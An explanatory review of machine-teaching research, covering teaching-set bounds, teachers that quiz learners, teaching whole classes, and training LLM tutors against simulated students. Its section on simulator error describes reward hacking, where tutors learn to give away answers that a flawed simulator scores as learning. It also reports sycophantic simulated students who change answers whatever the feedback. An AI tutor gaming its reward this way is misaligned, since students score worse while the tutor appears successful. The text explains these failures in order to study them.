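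Let N be the number of hypotheses the learner considers, and δ a small probability of failure, which also sets the scale of the cutoffs. The expected number of examples is then at most:

> (1 + t · log₂(2m)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With δ at 1 percent, the bound is about 264 examples for thresholds on 1,000 numbers and about 790 for thresholds on a million. It is useless for the eight numbers above, where it far exceeds the number of items, but it grows slowly enough to be valuable in large domains.

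The guarantee holds only if the target is among the learner's hypotheses and the learner never contradicts an earlier example. The teacher must know an upper limit on N, but not the hypotheses themselves.

The method also needs many answers from the learner. With 1,000 numbers, it could take about 22 rounds of 1,000 questions each. Dasgupta and colleagues consider it better suited to teaching machines than people, and they prove that no method can avoid checking every item. If the learner is unsure about a single mushroom, the teacher can't be certain it has resolved that doubt until it has asked about or shown every mushroom in the basket.

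For machines, the method can shrink a training set. From 4,000 points in two crescent shapes, it picked 19 that were enough to train a support vector machine. From 60,000 handwritten digits, it picked 4,445. The program stopped once accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from training on the full set, so the smaller sets didn't have to reproduce the original classifier exactly.

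The teacher's job is much easier if the learner can also say when it is unsure. The teacher goes through the items once in random order, asks about each, and shows the answer only if the learner's remaining hypotheses disagree. With 500 white and 500 black numbers, a threshold learner would be unsure only when a number lay closer to the boundary than any earlier number of its color, which happens about 14 times on average. The teacher still asks 1,000 questions but needs only one pass. Dasgupta and colleagues doubt that people could report their uncertainty this precisely, and suggest that a person might say "unsure" only when the uncertainty was substantial.

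### When the learner cannot reach the target

Suppose 1 to 3 are white, 4 to 6 are black, and 7 and 8 are white. A threshold learner can't represent this, and its best rule, "black from 4", gets 7 and 8 wrong. The algorithm would keep raising the weights of 7 and 8 until it showed one of them as white, and no threshold would then fit all the examples.

Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, extended the model to this case by having the teacher aim for the best approximation the learner can reach. They also proved better bounds for two more cooperative kinds of learner, one that picks at random among the rules that fit the examples and one that prefers rules close to its current one. The original guarantee has to hold even for a learner that always picks the rule least helpful to the teacher.

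### Exams for a learner with different features

A teacher who knows the learner's updating rule can get by with far fewer questions. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Weiyang Liu's group considers a gradient learner that describes each item by its own features, which the teacher can't see. Write x for the teacher's description of an item and G(x) for the learner's. The teacher can't read the learner's parameters w, but it can look for parameters v that give the same answers in its own terms:

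> v · x = w · G(x), for every item x

The teacher finds v by giving the learner an exam. If the teacher uses two features, it might ask about the items (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the learner answers 3 and −1, v is (3, −1), and the teacher can predict that the learner will answer 1 for the item (2, 5). The teacher then picks the next example as an omniscient teacher would, but uses v in place of w.

With d features, an exam takes d questions if the learner answers with numbers or probabilities. If it answers only yes or no, the exam takes on the order of d² questions, multiplied by factors that grow with the accuracy required. For 24 features, that means at least several hundred questions instead of 24. In the yes/no case, the teacher must also know the overall size of the learner's parameters, because doubling all of them would not change any answer.

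How often the teacher has to set an exam depends on G. When the learner takes a step on an example x, w moves in the direction G(x), so for a linear G, v moves in the direction GᵀGx. If G only rotates the features, this direction is x, and the teacher can calculate every later state from one exam. If G stretches some features more than others, the teacher can't predict the step and needs an exam before each example. The teacher can reuse the same questions, which the researchers' count of about d includes only once, but the learner has to answer them every time.

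When the learner's exam answers are exact numbers, the teacher needs no more examples than an omniscient one, but it must also give the exams. With yes/no answers, it can only estimate the learner's state. In simulations, the learner still learned much faster than from random examples, and nearly as fast as with the omniscient teacher. Those comparisons didn't count the exam steps, so they show only how many examples were saved, not the total effort. Less accurate exams also make the lesson longer, and if they are inaccurate enough, the guaranteed speed is no better than with random examples. If the answers are yes/no and the teacher must choose from a fixed pool of items, fast teaching is no longer guaranteed.

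Exams can also uncover the learning rate, which greatly harmed teaching when the teacher got it wrong. The teacher sets an exam, gives one example, and sets another exam to see how far the learner moved. With 24 features and numerical answers, this takes 48 questions and one example. If the learner forgets a random part of what it learns after each step, a teacher who knows only its starting point will lose track of it, but the teacher can still teach it quickly by continuing to set exams.

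### Correcting a wrong model by asking

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, asked how much such questions help when the teacher has a model of the learner but the model is wrong. Their learner estimates an average. Suppose the target is 12, and the learner gives its starting belief the same weight as one example. A teacher who thinks the learner starts at 10 shows 14, expects this to bring the estimate to 12, and then shows 12 from there on. If the learner really starts at 4, its estimate after n examples is:

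> 12 − 6/(n + 1)

The learner's estimate is still off by 1 after five examples and by 0.1 after 59. If the teacher had first asked for the estimate, the learner would have answered 4, and a single example of 20 would have brought the estimate to 12.

Asking helps even if the teacher is also wrong about how the learner updates. Suppose the learner moves only a quarter of the way toward each example, while the teacher expects it to move halfway. If the teacher asks before every example, the learner goes from 4 to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5. If the teacher asks only once, it shows 20 and then repeats 12, and the learner reaches 10.3 after the same number of examples. The teacher's model is equally wrong in both cases, but a teacher that keeps asking can choose each example based on where the learner actually is.

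Melo and colleagues tested this with 62 engineering students, who had to work out the average monthly rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed city. In each round, students guessed, then saw a rent that the researchers presented as real. One group saw rents computed from each student's latest guess. A second group saw random rents, and a third saw rents from a teacher that estimated each student's beliefs from their first three guesses and ignored later ones.

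After eight rounds, and again after 30, the group whose teacher used every guess had significantly smaller errors than either of the other groups. The teacher that stopped using the guesses did little better than random rents. Since all three groups made a guess in every round, being asked to guess can't explain the difference.

The method has a drawback that the error measure doesn't capture. Under the same assumption about weights, a student who guessed $1,400 in a city that averages $1,000 would next see a rent of about $600. Because the rents are chosen to offset students' mistakes, students end up near the right average but could learn something quite wrong about how much rents vary.

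A teacher can use questions to find a hidden penalty too. If the ridge learner has seen the label 4 at x = 1 and now predicts 1 there, its λ must be 3, because 4/(1 + 3) = 1. The teacher can then bring the slope to 2 by adding the label 6 at x = 1. *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and Goodman, 2022) automated this diagnosis with a statistical method that estimates λ from a few questions. Five questions were enough to teach the learner with very little error, while guessing λ at random could lead to arbitrarily large errors.

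With support vector machines, however, answers that named only the class carried too little information, so the researchers had the learner report its distance from the boundary. Diagnosis still made no difference, because learners separated the classes with or without it. The procedure for finding λ also trains the learner from scratch on a new trial lesson before each probe, which a teacher could not do with a person.

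### When watching the learner helps

Questions are useful in these cases because the teacher lacks information about the learner. A teacher that already knows the hypotheses and how the learner chooses among them may gain nothing by watching it. Chen and colleagues proved that watching doesn't reduce the worst-case number of examples for version-space learners that have no preferences among the remaining hypotheses, or for those with one fixed ranking. A learner without preferences could move to any hypothesis that still fits, so the teacher has to rule out every wrong one, whichever the learner holds now. The teacher also doesn't need to watch a gradient learner whose starting point it knows, since it can calculate each step in advance.

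Adapting can help if the learner's next choice depends on its current hypothesis and if it has several equally attractive choices. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the learner has to find one or two rectangles on a grid. Suppose it has drawn an extra rectangle, a strip of 16 cells. The teacher marks a cell near the middle as outside, and the learner moves one end of the strip to exclude it, keeping either the left part or the right part. A teacher who sees which part remains can mark the middle of that, and removes the whole strip with five examples. Without seeing the learner's choices, the teacher has to mark all 16 cells, because the learner could always have kept a part that contains an unmarked cell.

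People seem to prefer small changes. In a study with 215 crowd workers, those who had drawn two rectangles and could have switched to one stayed with two in 89 percent of cases. However, the interface let them drag the edges of their existing rectangles, which may have encouraged small edits.

Chen and colleagues then taught another 200 people. The adaptive teacher did best overall and random examples did worst. When the target had two rectangles, a set-cover lesson worked nearly as well as the adaptive one. The adaptive teacher had a large advantage when people started with two rectangles and had to end with one, as in the strip example.

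### Learners that report what they believe

A learner can also volunteer information. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027, released in August 2026 ahead of its conference), a person teaches a robot by showing it pairs of arrangements and marking the better one. Several people take turns, so each teacher's understanding of the robot goes out of date while someone else is teaching.

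The researchers measure this gap in bits, where each bit is one halving of the possibilities. If the robot has narrowed the possibilities to a sixteenth but the teacher believes it has narrowed them only to a quarter, the gap is two bits. A new pair that the teacher expects to rule out three-quarters of what remains, or two bits, may then give the robot no new information.

The robot can correct the teacher's view of what it knows by showing the teacher a pair it can already rank. One version of the robot picks the pair that best summarizes its belief. The other models what the teacher thinks the robot knows and picks the true statement that corrects that view the most.

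In simulations with four alternating teachers, teachers who always knew the robot's state needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a set level of accuracy. Those who received corrective statements needed 0.95, and those who received no statements needed 1.1. Summaries did not help when there were 20 or more features. A robot that chose its own questions needed 1.6 rounds per feature, so even teachers with outdated information about the robot were better than no teacher.

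In one study, 101 people taught a simulated robot to set a table, taking turns with a program whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot became more accurate when it made corrective statements than when it made summaries or no statements, but the effects were small (0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations). During people's own turns, the robot didn't improve significantly more with corrective statements than with summaries. The robot chooses its statements by assuming that people revise their picture of it just as its model predicts, which is doubtful. A human student would find it even harder to choose such statements, because people can't report their own beliefs exactly, as a program can.

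### Questions for human students

In Rafferty and colleagues' letter task, a quiz question took about seven seconds. At that rate, a 24-question exam before every example would add nearly three minutes per example. A teacher can save time by asking only when the answer could change what it does next.

People also make slips and lucky guesses. If a student slips on 2 percent of the items they know, a quiz on 1,000 items will produce about 20 false mistakes. Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm stops only when there are no mistakes, so it would almost never stop. On yes/no questions, a student who guesses will be right half the time, so the teacher will miss half the gaps. Repeating a question is a poor remedy because a student may remember the previous answer or take the repetition as a hint that it was wrong.

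Melo and colleagues allow for noisy answers, but their analysis assumes that the noise shrinks to zero as the lesson goes on. Early noise matters most in their model. If the learner in the example above said 6 when its estimate was 4, the teacher would show 18 instead of 20, and the learner would reach 11 instead of 12.

These methods also assume that asking a question doesn't change the learner. But in the flashcard models, every review is a question, and answering it changes how fast the student forgets. A planner could account for this by giving each quiz its own probability of changing what the student believes, but the teacher would then have to estimate those probabilities too. The problem is smaller when learners already give answers as part of the exercise. Chen and colleagues' learners drew their rectangles after every example, so the teacher could see their current hypothesis without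 asking an extra question.

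## One lesson for many different learners

A teacher who knows exactly how every student learns may still be unable to teach them all with one lesson. Suppose two students fit a line through the origin by ridge regression, the first with no penalty (λ = 0) and the second with λ = 1. The target slope is 1, and the teacher can show only one example, at x = 1. From a label y, the first student learns a slope of y and the second learns y/2. The first therefore needs the label 1 and the second needs the label 2, so any label leaves at least one of them with the wrong slope.

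A longer lesson doesn't solve the problem. Write p for the sum of the products xy in the lesson and s for the sum of the squared x values. A ridge learner's slope is then p/(s + λ), so to teach both students a slope of 1, p would have to equal both s and s + 1. Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, note that no finite lesson can exactly teach two ridge learners with different penalties. (A teacher with one student whose λ is unknown faces the same equations.)

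### The worst-off learner and the average learner

If someone has to end up with an error, the teacher must decide how to share it out. The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues propose do this differently. Write θ̂_λ for what a student with penalty λ learns, and f(λ) for the share of the class with that penalty:

> worst-off learner: minimize over D the largest TeachingRisk(θ̂_λ) in the class, plus c · TeachingCost(D)
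>
> average learner: minimize over D the sum of f(λ) · TeachingRisk(θ̂_λ), plus c · TeachingCost(D)

With one example, the two objectives lead to different labels:

| Lesson | Error with λ = 0 | Error with λ = 1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 4/3, best for the worst-off | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| Label 1.2, best on average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Separate labels, 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

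The choice matters more when one kind of student is rare. Suppose nine students have no penalty and one has λ = 1. A teacher who cares about the worst-off student still uses the label 4/3, which leaves all ten students off by 1/3. A teacher who minimizes the average squared error uses a label of about 1.03, which leaves the nine off by 0.03 and the tenth off by 0.49.

Zhu, Liu and Lopes also mention a teacher who gives up on a fixed fraction of the class, which they call ethically questionable but say happens in practice. Here, giving up on one student in ten would mean using the label 1, which leaves the tenth student with an error of 0.5. The average objective leaves that student almost as badly off, although nobody has decided to give up on them. The worst-off objective has a drawback too, because nine students end up with an error of 1/3 in order to reduce the tenth student's error by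 about 0.15.

### How differences lengthen the lesson

Zhu, Liu and Lopes choose the worst-off objective. They fix the largest acceptable error, r, and look for the fewest examples that bring every student within it. For ridge learners, when x can be at most 1 in size and the target is larger than r, the number is:

> n = (λ_max − λ_min) · |θ*| / (2r) − (λ_max + λ_min) / 2, rounded up, and at least 1

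If the acceptable error is 0.1, the two students above need five examples. The number of students doesn't appear in the formula, because one of the two students with the most extreme penalties always has the largest error. Adding a thousand students with penalties between 0 and 1 would not lengthen the lesson.

The same is true of Bayesian learners who estimate an average and differ only in their starting estimates:

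> n = (σ²/σ₀²) · (spread / (2r) − 1), rounded up, and at least 1

Here σ² is the variance of the quantity, σ₀² is the variance of each student's prior, and the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest starting estimates. Suppose the true average is 12, the students start between 4 and 10, the two variances are equal, and r is 0.5. The teacher needs five examples that add up to 65. A student who starts at 4 then reaches 11.5, and one who starts at 10 reaches 12.5.

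This lesson is exactly right for a student who starts at 7. Zhu, Liu and Lopes say that such results can justify teaching to the average student under certain assumptions. But 7 is the midpoint between the lowest and highest starting points, so it remains the teacher's best aim even if nearly everyone starts at 9.

### Dividing a class into sections

Students who hold firmly to their starting estimates need a much longer lesson. If σ² is ten times σ₀², the class above needs 50 examples. The teacher needs far fewer if the class is divided into sections with similar starting estimates. One example is enough for a section whose spread is at most 2r(1 + σ₀²/σ²), which is 1.1 here, so six sections need six examples in total.

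Those six examples are strange, though. The section that starts near 4 has to see a value of about 86 when the true average is 12, whereas the values in the 50-example lesson average 13. The model assumes that students will accept the 86 as an ordinary example, but people might not.

Zhu, Liu and Lopes also simulated 1,000 ridge learners with penalties from 0.1 to 10, using a target slope of 1 and an acceptable error of 0.1.

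| Division of the class | Sections | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 45 |
| Best possible sections | 12 | 12 |
| Best equal-sized sections of similar students | about 20 | 21 |
| Individual lessons | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Random sections were a bad choice because each was likely to include both students with high penalties and students with low ones, so each needed about as many examples as the whole class.

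Individual lessons rank worst because the total counts every example in every section as work for the teacher. Each student sees 45 examples in the undivided class, but only one in a class split into 12 sections or in an individual lesson. The case for sections is therefore weaker for a computer tutor, which can produce another example with almost no extra work. The total leaves out the work of finding each student's penalty, which the teacher must know to form the sections.

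### A class of gradient learners

Gradient learners can share a lesson more easily. If one student has a slope of 0 and another has a slope of 2, the accurate label 1 at x = 1 moves both toward the target slope of 1. Neither student has a ridge penalty that keeps pulling its slope away from the target.

Yeo and colleagues study a teacher who knows every student's parameters and learning rate. Write g for the gap between a student's parameters and the target, u for the direction of the example x, and L for its length. An accurate example reduces the student's squared distance to the target by:

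> α · (u · g)², where α = ηL²(2 − ηL²)

The teacher averages this over the class and picks the direction with the largest average, which is roughly the one in which the class as a whole is most wrong.

Suppose three students have gaps of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and ηL² is 1 for all of them. The teacher starts with the first parameter because the average reduction there is 4/3, compared with 2/3 for the second. This example brings the first student to the target and doesn't affect the others. An example for the second parameter then corrects both remaining students, although one is too high and the other too low. With two parameters and equal learning rates, two examples would also be enough for 300 students.

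When learning rates differ, each example closes only part of some students' gaps, so the teacher has to return to the same directions. Yeo and colleagues prove that the number of examples is on the order of:

> min(d, N) · log(1/ε)

Here d is the number of parameters, N is the number of students, and ε is the acceptable average squared distance. Teaching the students one by one takes on the order of N · log(1/ε) examples. With 300 students and 25 parameters, teaching the students together lowers the factor in front of the logarithm from 300 to 25.

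The bound omits a constant that depends on the slowest students. If the teacher makes every example short enough to suit the fastest student, a student who learns at a hundredth of that rate will close only 1 percent of the gap in the chosen direction. Longer examples help slow students, but an example of ideal length for one student moves anyone who learns more than twice as fast further from the target. Yeo and colleagues therefore suggest grouping students whose learning rates lie within a factor of two. Rates from 0.05 to 0.25 would need three groups.

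### Simulated classes and a handwriting robot

In simulations with 300 students, the class's average error shrank at a steady rate, as the theorem predicts. Even with noisy information about the students' parameters, the teacher needed far fewer examples to teach the class together than a teacher with perfect information needed in total to teach each student separately.

Yeo and colleagues then compared ways of dividing the class. They scored each one by adding the teacher's total number of examples to a weighted average of the number each student needed, so a lower score was better. An undivided class scored best when students were similar and their time had little weight. Individual lessons were best when students' time had a lot of weight, and groups were best in between. In a varied class, grouping students by learning rate even reduced the total number of examples the teacher gave.

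For a more realistic class, they used the moth and butterfly images and the 67 crowd workers' hypotheses that also appear in Devidze and colleagues' simulation. They identified four types of mistaken hypothesis and added small variations to these to create 60 simulated students. When all four types were in one class, the teacher showed a tiger moth first. This helped students who mistook tiger moths for butterflies, but students who mistook butterflies for moths would have gained more from seeing a butterfly. When students were grouped by type of mistake, the teacher needed only a few more examples in total, and each student needed considerably fewer.

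In the handwriting application, a robot writes badly on purpose so that a child can correct it. Yeo and colleagues trained a program to generate letters from the handwriting of 1,014 children, and scored the letters for distortion, rotation and shakiness. They grouped children by which two of these problems they had, and computed a sequence of cursive f's for each group. In the sequence for children with shaky, rotated writing, the letters gradually become smoother and more upright. Yeo and colleagues gave every modeled child the same constant learning rate. They present the sequences as examples of what the method chooses, and report no measurements of whether any child's handwriting improved.

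Some work on teaching several learners at once avoids the conflict. In *Nonparametric Teaching for Multiple Learners* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), each learner has its own target, such as the red, green or blue part of a picture, and can receive its own examples.

### When learners can share a demonstration

A longer lesson can bring ridge learners as close to the target as the teacher likes. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) shows that this isn't always possible with demonstrations. Its learners see the right action in various situations, infer the rewards, and then plan their own actions. The same action can have different effects for different learners.

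In an example based on theirs, a learner can take a nearby prize worth 1 point per step, or go through a heavy door to a prize worth 2 points per step. A point earned at one step counts for 80 percent as much as a point earned the step before. For a strong learner, going through the door is worth 6.4 points and taking the nearby prize is worth 4. A weak learner who opens the door on only one try in ten can expect about 2.3 points from trying, so it should take the nearby prize.

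If the teacher demonstrates opening the door, the weak learner infers rewards that would justify the effort and keeps pushing the door. If the teacher demonstrates taking the nearby prize, the strong learner settles for it too. If the teacher leaves this choice out of the lesson, neither learner can tell which prize is better.

Lopes and Melo conclude that two learners can share a demonstration only if the right actions are the same for both. That condition is sufficient but not always necessary, as a variation on one of their constructions shows. Suppose two robots can both move from a cold room to a warm one by pressing the left button. Once there, one robot has to press left to stay and the other has to press right. A teacher who demonstrates only the move from the cold room shows both robots that the warm room is better, and each can work out which button keeps it there. A shared demonstration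 therefore has to leave out situations where the learners should act differently, but still let them work out what to do there.

Lopes and Melo's solution is to show the whole class every demonstration that suits all the learners and to give the remaining demonstrations individually. They tested it on pairs of simulated learners. In the tooth-brushing task, for example, one learner couldn't hold the brush and the toothpaste at once, and in the addition task, one was likely to forget a carried digit unless it was written down. Effort in the table is the number of situations demonstrated divided by the total number in the task.

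| Task | Loss if both get A's lesson | Loss if both get B's lesson | Effort, separate lessons | Effort, shared then separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 4% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Addition with carrying | 5% | 44% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Random tasks | 4.4% | 1.2% | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Learners who differ in patience | 49% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both separate lessons and the combined method taught every learner perfectly. Sharing saved no effort in the addition task because the two learners should follow completely different steps. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) adds a method for teachers who can give only one demonstration. This method takes the least effort, but some learners may not learn the task fully.

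### Evidence from people

People can also differ in which things they see as similar. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied this by arranging items on a grid. The teacher was a program that had the same items as the student but in a different arrangement. It revealed one labeled item from each category, and the student labeled the rest.

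In an experiment with 480 people, each with their own teacher, students generally labeled more items correctly when the teacher's arrangement was more closely aligned with theirs. A teacher with no labeling errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same accuracy as one with a 40 percent error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rates after the lessons, in their analysis. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, partly because people often didn't give an item the label of its nearest labeled neighbor.

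The researchers studied whole classes only in simulation. A teacher who chose examples to maximize the class's average accuracy did well with one student, but accuracy fell quickly as the class grew and then leveled off. This fits Zhu, Liu and Lopes's finding that how much students in a class differ matters more than how many there are, since new students from the same pool eventually add little variety. In another simulation, matching students to teachers by both alignment and error rate generally worked better than random matching. For the top-performing students, it also worked better than sending everyone to the most accurate teacher.

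None of these experiments compares a shared optimized lesson with lessons optimized for each person. Melo, Guerra and Lopes's rent study comes closer, but none of its groups received a good common lesson, so it can't show how much worse such a lesson would have been than individual ones.

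## Training tutors against simulated learners

A tutor that talks with students has to respond to whatever they say, so its lessons can't be a fixed list of examples. Developers can train such a tutor by reinforcement learning, in which the tutor tries explanations, a program scores the results, and training makes the explanations that score well more likely. As with flashcard schedulers, this takes more practice than real students could provide, so developers often use simulated learners. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of tutors built on large language models (programs that generate text, such as GPT), calls the dependence on a believable simulated student the most overlooked issue in the field.

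The training problem has the same two levels as the search for a teaching set:

> maximize over π: the average of Reward(θ̂)
>
> subject to: θ̂ = the state the simulated learner reaches when π teaches it

Here π is the tutor's policy, its rule for what to say or do next given the conversation so far. The policy replaces the teaching set, and the simulated learner replaces the learning rule. The reward replaces the teaching risk, with the sign reversed because the tutor maximizes reward instead of minimizing risk. Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each turn. With ridge regression, the teacher could solve an equation for the best label, but no equation links the wording of a hint to a student's reply, so the tutor has to learn by trial and error.

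### A chess tutor trained on simulated players

Ke Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a chess tutor this way in *StudentSim*. (This is a different group from the one that studied cooperative inference.) Each round of training starts with a position from a real online game and a bad move a player made there. The tutor writes guidance, a simulated player reads it and picks a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish measures how much better the new move is.

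The simulated player is a small language model trained on 100,000 records from 100 players. Some records pair a position with the player's actual move. Others add guidance about a bad move, and from these the model learns to respond with the move the guidance was meant to lead to.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues left one tutor without reinforcement learning and trained another with GPT-5.4 as the student. Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' guidance without knowing which tutor wrote it.

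| Tutor | Responses with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained simulator as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

No learner used any of these tutors, so the ratings show what strong players thought of the explanations, not whether anyone's chess improved.

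The comparison also can't show that a more realistic student made the tutor better. The reward based on the trained simulator had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, one for following the intended teaching style and one that penalized mistakes about the board. The largest gains were in personalization and accuracy, which are close to what those two parts rewarded. The two trained tutors differed by only 0.23 points in the quality of their guidance. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra parts depend on the trained simulator because they read its internal states, but a separate program could also check statements about a chessboard.

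*PEARL* (2026) uses another purpose-built simulator to train a tutor that teaches by asking questions. Its simulated student has separate components for what it understands and how it decides to respond.

### Two trials with real students

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that chooses one of 20 teaching strategies for a language model to follow, depending on the subject and topic. They trained it on simulated students with three levels of motivation. The reward came from another language model, which checked each conversation for 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding. They also tested the system on students.

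In simulation, the trained policy scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the tutoring company's existing prompt. In a randomized trial with 359 Dutch high school students, the policy scored 0.565 and the existing prompt 0.569, and the difference was not significant. The policy initially favored having the student explain the topic to the tutor. After feedback from real conversations, it switched to step-by-step coaching.

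The two results come from different versions of the policy. Chang and colleagues trained the simulated version for 16,000 steps, but stopped the live version's simulated training after 2,000 to avoid overfitting to the simulator, then updated it with data from the trial. The trial doesn't measure how the fully trained policy would have done. The score also measures the quality of a conversation rather than learning, and few students went on to do exercises that could have shown what they had learned.

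*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) reports a better result from a five-month Python course in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, but half got practice problems in a fixed order and half got problems that a planner chose for them. The planner models each student with three numbers: initial performance, the highest level the student could reach, and learning speed. It updates these estimates from the student's attempts and chatbot conversations, simulates many possible sequences of problems, and gives the student the first problem from the best sequence.

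Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the planner scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI help. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th to the 56th percentile.

This planner had less opportunity to exploit errors in its learner model than a tutor that writes its own explanations. It could choose only among four levels of difficulty, and teaching assistants had checked the problems. Chung and colleagues had also calibrated the model in a pilot with real students. The students' gains don't prove that the model was accurate, though. The analysis suggests that they came from greater engagement, which isn't one of the model's three numbers.

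### How much a wrong simulator can cost

Write J(π) for the average result a policy would achieve with real students, and Ĵ(π) for its average result in the simulator. Suppose the simulator is off by at most ε for every policy the developers could choose. They choose π̂, which has the highest simulated score, although π* would be best for real students. Then:

> J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε, because the simulator is off by at most ε for π̂
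>
> Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*), because π̂ has the highest simulated score
>
> Ĵ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − ε, because the simulator is off by at most ε for π*

Together, these give J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε, so the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The loss can approach this limit. If ε is 3 exam points, a policy worth 70 could look like 67, and a policy worth 64.1 could look like 67.1. The developers would choose the second and lose 5.9 points.

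The guarantee is useful only if ε is small for every policy, including unusual ones that training might find. Records of past lessons can't establish this, because they mostly contain ordinary teaching.

Suppose developers check a simulator against 1,000 recorded lessons. In 990 of them the tutor gave hints, and the simulator overestimates the exam score by one point. In the other ten the tutor gave away the answers, and the simulator overestimates the score by 30 points because it counts a copied answer as learned. The average error is only 1.3 points. But if the actual scores are 60 with hints and 45 with answers given away, the simulator will predict 61 and 75. Training will favor the tutor that gives away answers, and its students will score 15 points lower than they would have with hints.

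Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey describes a real case in which tutors tuned to give direct answers scored well on task success but poorly on teaching quality.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

When developers choose the tutoring policy with the highest simulated score, that score is likely to be too high, even if the simulator has no consistent bias. Suppose they compare 100 policies that are equally good for real students, and the simulator's error for each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top-scoring policy will look about 2.5 points better than it is, although it is no better than the other 99. With 1,000 policies, the average overestimate rises to about 3.2 points.

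Testing each policy on more simulated students makes its score more precise but doesn't correct these errors, which come from differences between the simulator and real people.

Choosing a policy by simulated score can still be worthwhile if the policies really differ. Suppose their true values and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest simulated score then appears about 3.5 points better than the average policy and is really about 1.8 points better. If the simulator's errors instead have a standard deviation of 3, the chosen policy appears 7.9 points better but is only 0.8 points better.

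Choosing the highest-scoring policy from a fixed list favors policies that the simulator overestimates. Reinforcement learning doesn't usually score a fixed list, but it has the same bias because it keeps moving toward higher scores. The bias is smaller when the policies are similar, because the simulator tends to make similar errors about them.

### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares replies written by language models with those of real students, using online chats in which human tutors helped middle school students with math. The models received each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the student's next reply. The table shows how often the model's reply matched the real one in the kind of action (such as answering or asking for help), in whether it was right or wrong, and, when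 the real student made an error, in the error itself.

| Simulated student | Same kind of action | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 told to act like a student | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a similar conversation as an example | 51% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini with extra reasoning | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real student replies | 67% | 57% | 7% |
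| GPT-4.1 with a summary of how this student behaved | 51% | 68% | 19% |

The models given only instructions answered correctly too often. This helped them in the third column because real students were right most of the time. The last model had an unfair advantage because its summary described the conversation it was supposed to predict, but it still reproduced fewer than one error in five.

Matching one student's exact error is a harsh test because students are partly unpredictable, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulator would score. A tutor might only need simulated students who make common mistakes about as often as real ones do. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It found that simulated and real students shared the same most common wrong answer on only about 31 to 47 percent of questions, modestly above chance. The simulations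 were better at estimating how difficult a question was. Most models that were weaker at math made better simulated students.

The simulated student's response to teaching matters even more for training a tutor. If a student adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, feedback about that mistake should change the student's answer more often than feedback about a different mistake. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven language models playing students changed their answers at high and nearly equal rates whatever the feedback. If a simulated student corrects itself 80 percent of the time after either kind of feedback, a tutor rewarded for those corrections gets the same reward for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, so the reward doesn't train it to tell them apart.

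In chess, Yang and colleagues' simulators predicted a player's actual move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4. After reading guidance, they switched to the correct move 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.4. This second measure doesn't test whether the real player would have switched too. A language model wrote the guidance for existing records, so there were no real players' responses to compare. The simulators may therefore be much easier to teach than people.

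There is less evidence about learning over time. Scarlatos and colleagues estimated changes in knowledge with another model instead of a later test. Yang and colleagues measured a single revision after guidance and left simulating how students acquire, retain and forget knowledge to future work. A simulator that matches every student reply in a conversation could still be wrong about what the student will remember the following week.

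### Testing a policy on several learner models

Developers can guard against errors in one simulator by using others. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed a systematic way to do this in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), after an experiment with a tutoring program for fractions. Their student model had predicted that a new policy for choosing activities would work much better than a standard one, but the new policy did no better with real students.

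The prediction was unreliable because the same kind of model was used to optimize and evaluate the policy. A robust evaluation matrix has a row for each policy and a column for each plausible learner model, and each entry is the result that model predicts for that policy. In this made-up example, learner A improves steadily with practice, learner B forgets, and learner C has to master easy skills before hard ones.

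| Policy | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 65 | 64 | 66 |
| New policy optimized for A | 90 | 62 | 55 |
| Simpler new policy | 72 | 70 | 69 |

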